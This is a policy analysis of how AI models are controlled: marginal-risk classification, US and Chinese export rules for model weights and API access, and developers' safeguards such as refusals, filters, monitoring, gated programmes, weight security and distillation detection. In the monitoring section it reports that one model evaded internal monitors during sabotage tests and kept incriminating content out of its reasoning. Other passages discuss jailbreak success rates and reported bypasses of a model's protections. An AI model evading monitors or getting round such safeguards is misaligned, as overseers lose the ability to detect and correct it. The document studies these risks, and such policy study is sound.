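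Classifying models by marginal risk also rewards developers for releasing second. Two companies might have equally capable unpublished models, both well beyond any open model. If one company publishes, the other can argue that its own release would add almost no risk. The burden of proof therefore falls on whichever company releases first, and a cautious company can end up following the standards of the least cautious one.

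The second release may also be harmful. A model with the same test score may be small enough to run on a laptop, cheaper to run in many copies, or easier to fine-tune. Any of these differences could give the ability to people who could not use the first model.

Defenders of marginal risk rightly reply that an individual developer cannot undo the first thirty releases. Withholding the thirty-first would leave the hospital's risk at 4% instead of 4.1%, and would deny the hospital's own security staff a useful tool. A company deciding alone is right to measure the difference its own decision makes. The argument is weaker for a government, which can write rules for all the developers under its jurisdiction and negotiate with other governments about the rest.

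Defences may also improve between releases. A software company can use a new model to find and fix flaws, so the chance of an attack might fall back to 3.9% before the next model appears. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues included defences in their framework for this reason. The lag of open models also helps if defenders can use a closed model for several months before attackers can download an equivalent open one. This is more plausible for software, which a company can sometimes patch in days, than for biology, where a new vaccine or wider screening of DNA orders takes much longer.

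A fixed baseline would deal with the objection more directly. OpenAI partly has one, because it asks whether a harm was possible in the same way with the tools of about 2021. A comparison with 2021 would measure the combined effect of the thirty releases at 3 points, however small each one was. DeepSeek's red lines could serve the same purpose at L2 and L3, as long as they don't change. But the accounts of the policy mention no red-line analysis at L1, the level a model drops to once someone else has published a better one.

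Closed developers also influence the baseline. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Following includes distillation and copying methods that American companies have shown to work. Since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open weights, a closed American release can bring forward the date when people can download a similar model. An assessment that assumes the developer's filters contain the closed release misses this effect. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held new models back for another six months, Chinese companies might lose about six months of fresh models to learn from.

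### Why plutonium keeps its status

The classification of plutonium does not depend on who already has it. The IAEA still defines 8 kg as one significant quantity, although several more countries have built nuclear weapons since it adopted that figure.

Plutonium's status as a controlled item is easy to keep fixed partly because plutonium has stayed scarce. One country's stock is not available to another, so a government that wants plutonium must make, buy or steal it. If plutonium were on open sale in unlimited amounts, refusing to export a few more kilograms would achieve as little as refusing to publish a model weaker than the best free one. The contrast between plutonium and AI models therefore does not show that it is a mistake to classify models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what is already available.

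Nuclear suppliers face the moving-baseline problem with dual-use equipment because several countries may be able to sell it. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, a member considering a sale should first consult any member that has refused an essentially identical one. Otherwise, each refusal would pass the order to a less careful supplier, who could argue that the buyer would have obtained the machine anyway. Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent arrangement. DeepSeek can delay a release, but if a rival publishes a stronger model in the meantime, DeepSeek's policy lowers the rating of the model it held back.

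Nuclear rules also separate an item's classification from the decision to export it. They classify a material by its enrichment and isotopic composition, and licensing officials then consider the buyer, the use and the alternatives. A regulator could treat models the same way by recording their dangerous abilities on a fixed scale and using availability only to decide which restrictions are still worthwhile. The hypothetical model would then keep its score of 70 in chemistry and biology after its rating fell to L1, and officials could see how many models with scores that high were already free to download.

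## Whether the law controls weights, models or access

After officials decide that a model is dangerous, they must specify what its developer may not do with it. In 2026, the US Commerce Department treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to restrict moving the technology across the border but leave most remote use unrestricted.

### Export, deemed export and publication

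The Export Administration Regulations, the American rules for dual-use items, define an export mainly as sending an item out of the United States, whether it is a physical good, software or technology. If the regulations cover a set of weights, a company that copies them to a server in Frankfurt has exported them, even if it owns the server. The regulations make an exception, under certain conditions, for files that stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient. An encrypted backup might qualify, but a working copy would be less likely to, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

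An export can also happen inside the United States. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee with protected status. The regulations treat the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A company may therefore need a licence to show a design to an Iranian engineer in Texas but not to a Canadian colleague. Letting the Iranian engineer operate a machine made from the design is not a release unless operating it reveals the design.

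The regulations generally do not cover published technology and software, meaning material that the public can get without restrictions on passing it on. Material offered as a free download on a public website counts as published. Some encryption software remains covered even after publication.

None of these definitions clearly covers a foreigner who uses a program over the internet. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security held in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud-based software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. For example, a customer in Paris who runs an American tax program through a browser sends in figures and gets back a result, but the program stays on the server. The provider has therefore supplied a service without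 exporting anything.

The same reasoning would apply to someone in Paris who asks a closed model a question. But when the bureau wrote its opinions, the sensitive item was usually the program itself, and its output revealed little. If a model writes attack code, its output may be the main danger.

### The letters of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter to the company. According to the full version of Mayer Brown's article, republished on Mondaq, the letter required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

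Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular exporter that it needs a licence for a particular product. HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026) calls these letters an informal tool that the bureau uses increasingly often. Nvidia received one in April 2025 about selling its H20 chips to China, and took a $5.5 billion charge. According to National Law Review, the only public record of that letter was Nvidia's securities filing. The Commerce Department didn't publish the Anthropic letter in the Federal Register either. National Law Review's account is based on a Congressional Research Service brief, IF13268, and Anthropic's statements.

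Mayer Brown attributes the security concern to public reports that an American company had contacted senior officials. The company said researchers had bypassed the models' protections and gained unrestricted use of the cyber capabilities, which included finding previously unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Duque (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* that the underlying facts were in dispute.

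If the reports were accurate, there was a serious case for controlling access as well as weights. An intelligence service that could reliably get past the filters would have gotten much of what it wanted from the models without stealing the weights. But a rule based on nationality is poorly suited to this threat, because it would not stop an American criminal, and a foreign service could work through an American company or a stolen account.

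Nationality is also hard to check. An API key identifies the customer, but not which employee is using the model. Anthropic announced that it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the letter did not restrict.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5, the version meant for ordinary customers, which returned on 1 July with additional protections.

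Accounts differ on what happened to the requirement for Mythos. National Law Review reported later in July that the model was still limited to approved American institutions. *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*, from the news digest Modern Action, reports that the department lifted the controls on both models. 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's city government, also lists a withdrawal of the order among its headlines for 6 July. These accounts are compatible if the department withdrew the licence requirement and Anthropic kept Mythos restricted anyway, but the department published no document showing whether that happened.

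### Was the letter lawful?

The letter cited two legal grounds. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can place interim controls on a technology if it is "emerging or foundational" and national security depends on it. The other ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence for particular exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

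The government's position is strongest on procedure. Under section 4817, interim controls can include informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress evidently expected some controls to begin with a letter. But the section also provides for public comment when officials identify the technologies it covers.

It is less clear what item the letter controlled. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau's earlier rule, 4E091, covered weights, and that the letter would be the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. The department might argue that export rules already cover some technology for developing intrusion software, and that a model able to write attack code supplies something similar. That argument could support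 a control on certain outputs or abilities, but it would not obviously support one on every use of a model that also does unrelated work, such as drafting contracts.

Another difficulty is that the bureau's own opinions on remote access, which companies had relied on for years, were still on its website when the letter went out. Members of Congress had also introduced a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau did not yet have this power. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose a law only to remove doubt. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent* raises the related objection that these powers were designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item between two parties, while an API is continuously available.

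The November 2026 rule on foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips fits the older approach better, because it controls the physical export of the chips. The department had used a similar method to control weights in January 2026, when it set conditions for selling H200-class chips to China. One condition was that cloud companies commit not to transfer model weights trained on those chips.

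The letter's worldwide scope is the hardest part to defend. The rule on military intelligence applies to named countries, but the letter applied to Canadians and Germans as well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever the country or use. The department could reply that a Chinese or Russian service would use an account in Canada, but that risk is a better reason to check Canadian customers' identities than to treat all of them as possible intelligence agents.

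Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive and forbid its enforcement (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. This argument matters because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the usual law under which companies challenge federal agencies. Published accounts describe the filing but no ruling. Fable's return ended the immediate harm to the company, so the government could argue that there is nothing left to decide. American courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did.

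As a more orderly method, Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau use 0Y521, its temporary classification for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent list entry. The bureau could then publish the technical properties that make a model dangerous, so that every developer would know whether its models were covered.

### What China proposes to control

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had been consulting AI and chip companies about stricter export controls since at least July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). MOFCOM's draft of 16 October, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue that the government has kept since 2001. Exporters need a licence for technologies listed as restricted and may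 not export those listed as prohibited.

The Beijing law firm behind Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 6 prohibited AI technologies and 17 restricted ones. Akin summarises the prohibited group as follows:

- large models offered as services after training on China's "core data";
- technology for generating malicious code and altering it to evade detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems;
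- high-performance AI agents (models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) for use in similarly sensitive settings;
- certain systems for checking whether media are AI-generated, used to manage risks from sending Chinese network data abroad.

The restricted group includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, other agent technology, some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. It also includes high-performing translation technology for Chinese and China's minority languages. ChinaTalk (2026) divides the entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property and those that mainly protect state security, and puts frontier models in the intellectual property category. So the draft is only partly a list of proliferation-sensitive items, and a model can be listed for its commercial value.

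The draft can cover a large model because of its training data or, under separate entries, because of its size and ability. The data entries use two categories from Chinese data law. Core data are the most important to national security and the economy, while important data are less sensitive but could still cause serious harm if leaked or misused. Training on core data makes a model prohibited, and training on important data makes it restricted.

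A model trained on important data can fall outside that entry if the data make up no more than 0.1% of the training set, such as 15 billion tokens out of 15 trillion. The developer must also have taken security measures, the model must not reproduce the data, and the data must not have substantially improved the model's ability to do core research in the field concerned. The entry also excludes important data that the public can lawfully obtain.

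The other entry restricts the "core technology" of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute;
- at least two trillion parameters, or weights;
- a place in the world's top ten when the export takes place.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal, working from the draft's annex, confirms that the tests are alternatives, as do Akin and ChinaTalk. A developer does not also have to fail the data test. A model outside the important-data entry can still fall under this one. Core technology includes the weights, key intermediate versions saved during training, source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient.

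The size test currently matters more than the compute test. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that the Chinese models with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. It also reports that four models exceeded two trillion weights. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates that it has 2.4 trillion weights and uses 95 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the compute would be 6 × (9.5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching the 10²⁶ threshold would take about 175 trillion tokens.

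The ranking test is much vaguer. The draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms but does not name any. According to ChinaTalk, a model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. A model could therefore need a licence because many people use it or because it is unusually good at refusing dangerous requests. Rankings also change, so a developer might sign a contract when its model ranked eleventh and have to apply for a licence if it rose to tenth before delivery.

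The comment period closed on 15 November. In early December, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the final scope as undecided, and HSF Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called the revised catalogue a proposal.

### When a Chinese model leaves China

MOFCOM considers it an export when restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026) quote a ministry spokesperson as saying that deploying a restricted model abroad would be an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, a website, an app or a software subscription would not. The American bureau took a position close to this in its three opinions.

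The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for lower-risk exports of restricted AI technology, with approval almost as soon as the developer applies. These would cover a developer's deployment on its own cloud abroad and the open-source release of restricted technology. A developer would need no licence for technology that is already public, but this exclusion covers only what the developer has published. A company that has released its weights but kept its training code private could still need a licence to send the code to a partner abroad.

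Running a "lightweight" version of a restricted model on a user's own device would also fall outside the controls. This exception is odd in a rule about movement, because the weights are stored on the device. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says the ministry has not defined this kind of deployment in detail, and warns companies not to rely on the label. If the final text doesn't limit how large or capable a lightweight model may be, a company could send abroad a compressed version that kept most of the original's ability.

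The answer about APIs concerns models in the restricted group. A model trained on core data would be in the prohibited group, and the answer leaves open whether a company could let foreigners use such a model remotely.

Companies already have to register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology in the draft. This requirement took effect on 16 October and includes exports that were under way but unfinished on that date. It covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign company, and MOFCOM can add other cases. Companies must report the technology's recipient, destination, purpose and expected price.

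ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the draft, they could use export controls against a similar purchase.

It is less clear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights. In ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says exporters must judge for themselves whether the requirement applies. The registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

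### Four acts under three rules

The table compares the former 4E091 control, the letter of 12 June and the Chinese draft. Each column assumes a model that its rule covers, and the Chinese column assumes a restricted model.

| Act | US control 4E091 | Letter of 12 June | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending weights to a customer abroad | Licence, with an exception for some companies from the US and partner countries | Licence | Licence |
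| Hosting the model on the developer's own servers abroad | Licence, with the same exception | Licence | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Letting someone abroad use it through an API | No licence | Licence for any foreign person | No licence |
| Publishing the weights | No licence | Unclear | Automatic licence for a new release; none for weights already public |

Suppose a Canadian engineer works for Anthropic in San Francisco. Under the general rules, the company might make a deemed export by giving her a copy of controlled weights, but not by letting her use a chat window. Under the June letter, the company also needed a licence to let her use the chat window. After the second letter, she could use Mythos 5, but the licence requirement still formally applied to Fable 5, the consumer version, until that model returned five days later.

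The Chinese draft would treat a Canadian working in Beijing differently, because giving her the weights in the office would not move them out of China, whereas sending them to her in Singapore would. But the draft concerns China's technology catalogue, which 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, describe as parallel to the separate dual-use regime and only partly overlapping with it. The dual-use law also covers supplying controlled items to foreign people and organisations, so giving her the weights in Beijing could be controlled if China moved models to the dual-use list.

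A customer in an allied country, such as a bank in Paris, could have used an American model through an API without a licence under 4E091, because the weights would not have moved. Under the June letter, Anthropic needed a licence to answer the bank's questions. The Chinese draft would let the bank use a restricted Chinese model through an API.

The results change if the bank wants to run the model on its own machines to keep customer data private. Receiving the weights would have required a licence under 4E091, although the bank might have qualified for the exception because France was one of the partner countries. The Chinese developer would also need a licence, and it could not count on the automatic one for its own cloud because the servers would belong to the bank.

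Export controls may cover some of a model's answers even where they don't cover API use. If a model replied to the bank with a controlled design for a centrifuge part, the American developer might have exported that design, just as if an employee had emailed it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal similarly warns Chinese companies that the exclusion for API services does not cover controlled technical material they supply with the service.

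4E091 exempted published weights. Under the Chinese draft, a company would have to apply for a licence before uploading a covered model to a public repository, but approval would be nearly immediate. The main difference from 4E091 is that Chinese officials would have a record of the release and a chance to object. ChinaTalk notes that the draft also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final text takes effect, because technology that is already public would be outside the controls.

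The June letter is harder to apply when a company publishes its weights. The letter required a licence before any foreign person received the weights of either model, which Anthropic had not published. A public upload would let foreign persons download them within minutes, but American export regulations generally don't cover published technology or require a licence to publish it. The department has not explained how an "is informed" letter would affect a company that decided to publish.

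If the company put the weights in a repository open only to researchers it had vetted, and did not let them pass on copies, it probably would not have published the weights under the US definition, so the exemption in 4E091 would not have applied.

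## How access to closed models is restricted

Export rules leave most day-to-day decisions about a closed model to its developer, which can refuse some requests, answer others with a weaker model, and close accounts. Developers combine several measures because each misses some kinds of misuse.

### Refusals, filters and monitoring

Refusal training changes the model itself by rewarding it for declining examples of dangerous requests. This stops many people who ask plainly for something harmful but works less well against jailbreaks. The model also can't distinguish a bank's security team from someone who plans to steal from the bank when either asks about a software flaw.

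OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures rest on OpenAI's word alone, and they describe attempts to defeat the refusals rather than ordinary use. A failure rate of 8.5% would still help a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, five of them would give a 36% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 0.36

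Developers therefore add filters, usually separate AI systems called classifiers that check requests and answers. If a filter stopped nine in ten of the jailbreaks that get past the model, 0.85% of attempts would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 4%. In practice, the model and filter are less independent than this calculation assumes, because wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card cover Astra without its production filters, so they don't measure how well the model and filters work together.

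Filters also stop harmless work. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches every malicious session but triggers in 5% of all sessions. In a million sessions it would trigger 50,000 times, and only 100 of those sessions would be malicious. A developer can make the filter less sensitive, but then it will miss more attacks.

Monitoring can find misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack divided into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI looks for such patterns across conversations and makes Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. But monitoring often detects misuse only after it has happened, so it may lead to a ban without preventing the first attack. It also requires the developer to keep customers' data. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies'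 platforms. It promises to log all human access to the data and not to train models on it, but a hospital with confidential records might still reasonably object.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is doing something unauthorised. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests where researchers told Astra to commit sabotage, it evaded the company's internal monitors.

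### Checks on the customer

Account and identity checks make a ban harder to evade, since a banned customer needs a new name or payment card as well as a new email address. They don't stop a criminal with a stolen account, or a properly identified customer with bad intentions.

Regional limits exclude whole countries. Anthropic, for example, does not offer commercial access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The company attributes the ban to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). Such limits deter businesses that need a lawful contract, but a reseller elsewhere can hide the real customer's location.

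Withdrawing a model is the most complete measure because it stops all new requests at once. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when a US government letter restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Withdrawal doesn't remove outputs that customers already have, such as attack code. It also disrupts legitimate uses, since a company that built its customer service on the model has to find another.

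Approved-user programmes, or gated access, give some customers functions that the developer blocks for everyone else. Vetting can distinguish a security engineer from a burglar when both ask an identical question, which a filter cannot do from the text alone. A dishonest employee or an intruder inside an approved organisation could still misuse the access, and this risk grows as the developer approves more organisations.

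### One model as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic at first relied on gated access alone. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Dataconomy (2026) reported that the programme included around 50 organisations. In June Anthropic launched a successor under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different filters.

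| Version at the June launch | Cyber filters | Biology and chemistry filters | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | Any customer |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defence | Off | On | Glasswing partners |
| Planned biology programme | On | Off | A small number of life-science researchers |

An approved biologist would therefore not get help with attacking computers. Governments similarly clear people only for the secrets their work requires.

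Requests that Fable's filters flag as involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic estimated that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. The biology filter is especially broad. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because models had become better at real laboratory science. It therefore chose to send most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model and to narrow the filter later.

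Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks with its filters on, but nobody in that test tried to evade them. In another test, outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, and found none. An external partner that Anthropic did not name found that Fable complied with no harmful single-message cyber requests, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

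But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. All of these results come from Anthropic's own announcement, though the institute's is the most believable because it counts against the product. Anthropic conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them so slow and costly that they could be detected before anyone used them widely. Reports of a bypass came within days of the launch, before the government's letter.

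### Staged releases at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has offered approved defenders adapted models as well as looser filters. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, along with $10 million in API grants for vetted security organisations. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, followed in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

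OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners whose names it shared with the government. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the company said in June it would limit new models to "trusted partners" at the government's request.

OpenAI divided access to Astra, which it rated Critical in cyber, into three tiers. Only a small group of "alpha testers" got the full cyber functions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Approved customers in its Daybreak programme could use Astra for common defensive tasks, and OpenAI planned to give some of them more advanced functions later. The standard version helps with work such as reviewing code for security flaws but refuses to create exploits,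 according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI warned that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The staged release also annoyed people who had to wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologised and promised wider access soon.

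Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September 2026. By then, three of the leading American developers had released a model in stages within six months.

### Who chooses the approved users

Developers originally chose their own partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a part in the choice. It told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers within 60 days. The framework was to let a developer:

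- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- choose those trusted partners together with the government.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a classified process for testing advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. Because the process is classified, a developer can't look up the threshold in advance, as an exporter can look up the 20% enrichment threshold for uranium. But the secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to stay just below the threshold.

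The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Officials finished the framework on time, and the White House went over it with leading AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers state-of-the-art closed models and excludes open ones. During the 30-day review, fewer of the developer's employees would have access to the model, and high-security systems would store it and log its users.

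CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework. The day before, sources had told Axios that basic questions remained open, including who reviews the models and how to define a covered model. One source complained that the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

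Accounts also differ on how much say developers still have in who gets access. CNBC reported in July that the government would have to approve the partners for Glasswing and Daybreak. Quartz (2026), summarising that report, describes a central body under a programme called Gold Eagle with authority to decide who gets new models. The White House (2026) instead describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies report and repair software flaws, a description that matches another part of the June order. It also says participation is voluntary.

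The order's text supports the White House's position, since it mentions choosing partners together and creates no power of approval. But a developer that had watched the Commerce Department restrict two Anthropic models by letter might hesitate to reject the government's choices, even if the arrangement is legally voluntary.

### Who is left out

Smaller AI developers have had trouble finding out what the rules are. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who was on the list of trusted partners. Semafor pointed out that companies outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join a framework they had not seen.

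For small organisations that only want to use the models, the problem is protecting themselves in time. Attackers can exploit a published flaw until everyone affected has installed a repair, and AI is giving defenders less time to do so. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. A large bank in Glasswing can use the same model to find its weak points before attackers do. A small bank outside the programme must wait for its suppliers to make repairs, although it also benefits when an approved company repairs software that both use.

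The June order partly reflects this. It directs officials to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate", easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that the government may ask companies that join as trusted partners to disclose sensitive information and to keep cooperating.

Independent researchers need access to check developers' claims. A company that approves only those it trusts can choose its own critics, and the researchers it excludes can't use a filtered public version to find out what the unfiltered model can do. Anthropic's plan to let security organisations apply for access more systematically would help if the company published its criteria and explained refusals.

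Foreign governments may have to rely on American goodwill for access to closed models. When companies first saw the framework, it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. A hospital in Canada may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, so excluding allies leaves shared systems exposed. There is still a reasonable case for starting with few partners, because access could leak from each one added. The Nuclear Suppliers Group deals with a similar problem by publishing lists and guidelines, so a foreign buyer at least knows what it has to prove.

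### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied the weights would escape all the developer's controls. The American research organisation RAND (2024) examined this risk through a literature review and interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A model's architecture is harder to guard because it is small enough for an engineer to remember.

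RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing incidents involving Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Meta had offered its weights only to approved researchers, but this restriction failed once someone passed on a copy.

RAND's five security levels grade a developer's defences by the attackers they should usually stop. The number of people and the budget listed for each type of attacker are rough guides to the scale of a single operation.

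| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One skilled person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
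| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The boundaries between security levels are points on a continuous scale, and the experts sometimes disagreed strongly, so reaching SL3 does not guarantee that a developer can stop a determined gang. A system disconnected from every network would be easier to defend, but customers need the model online at all hours.

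The large size of a model's weights can make them harder to steal. If a developer limited outgoing traffic from the relevant servers to one megabyte a second, copying a two-terabyte model over the network would take at least 23 days. Most employees and programs need only the model's answers, so the developer can give them an interface that never exposes the weights.

OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra, restricts access to them and isolates its development systems more strictly than before. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how well this works, partly because a full description would help attackers. A regulator could require an independent inspection, but would first have to decide which security level each model needs. The NRC's categories specify how well a plant must guard a given amount of plutonium, whereas RAND's levels describe protections without specifying which models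 need them. A rule might, for instance, require SL4 for any model with a Critical cyber rating.

### Distillation

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distillation also lets a rival gain some of a closed model's ability without stealing the weights. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

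| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically safe rewording |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and tool use |

The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic instead looked for coordination between accounts, such as shared payment methods and very large numbers of near-identical prompts. It found that resellers mixed this traffic with ordinary customers' requests and replaced banned accounts with new ones. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

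Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms, but it did not publish the underlying records. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly or to media requests when its article appeared, though their silence does not confirm the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. This adds some support, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

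Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't show how much the companies gained. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have collected about 0.75 billion tokens, or about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion it used to train DeepSeek-V3. Late in training, a small number of good examples can improve a model considerably, but they could not have replaced the rest of the training. MiniMax would have collected 65 billion tokens. At Fable 5's later price of $50 per million output tokens, those would cost $3.25 million, far less than the cost of training a leading model from scratch.

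Anthropic went further and argued that these companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. The published counts fit that argument better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. Anthropic also used the accusation to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

Anthropic responded to the fake accounts by improving detection, sharing information about them with other companies and the authorities, and beginning work on making Claude's answers less useful for training. It also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because the people behind the fake accounts had exploited these routes most often. Honest students, researchers and small companies now have to go through the checks too. Fable's distillation filter came later, but distillers it catches still receive answers from Opus 4.8, itself a strong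 model.

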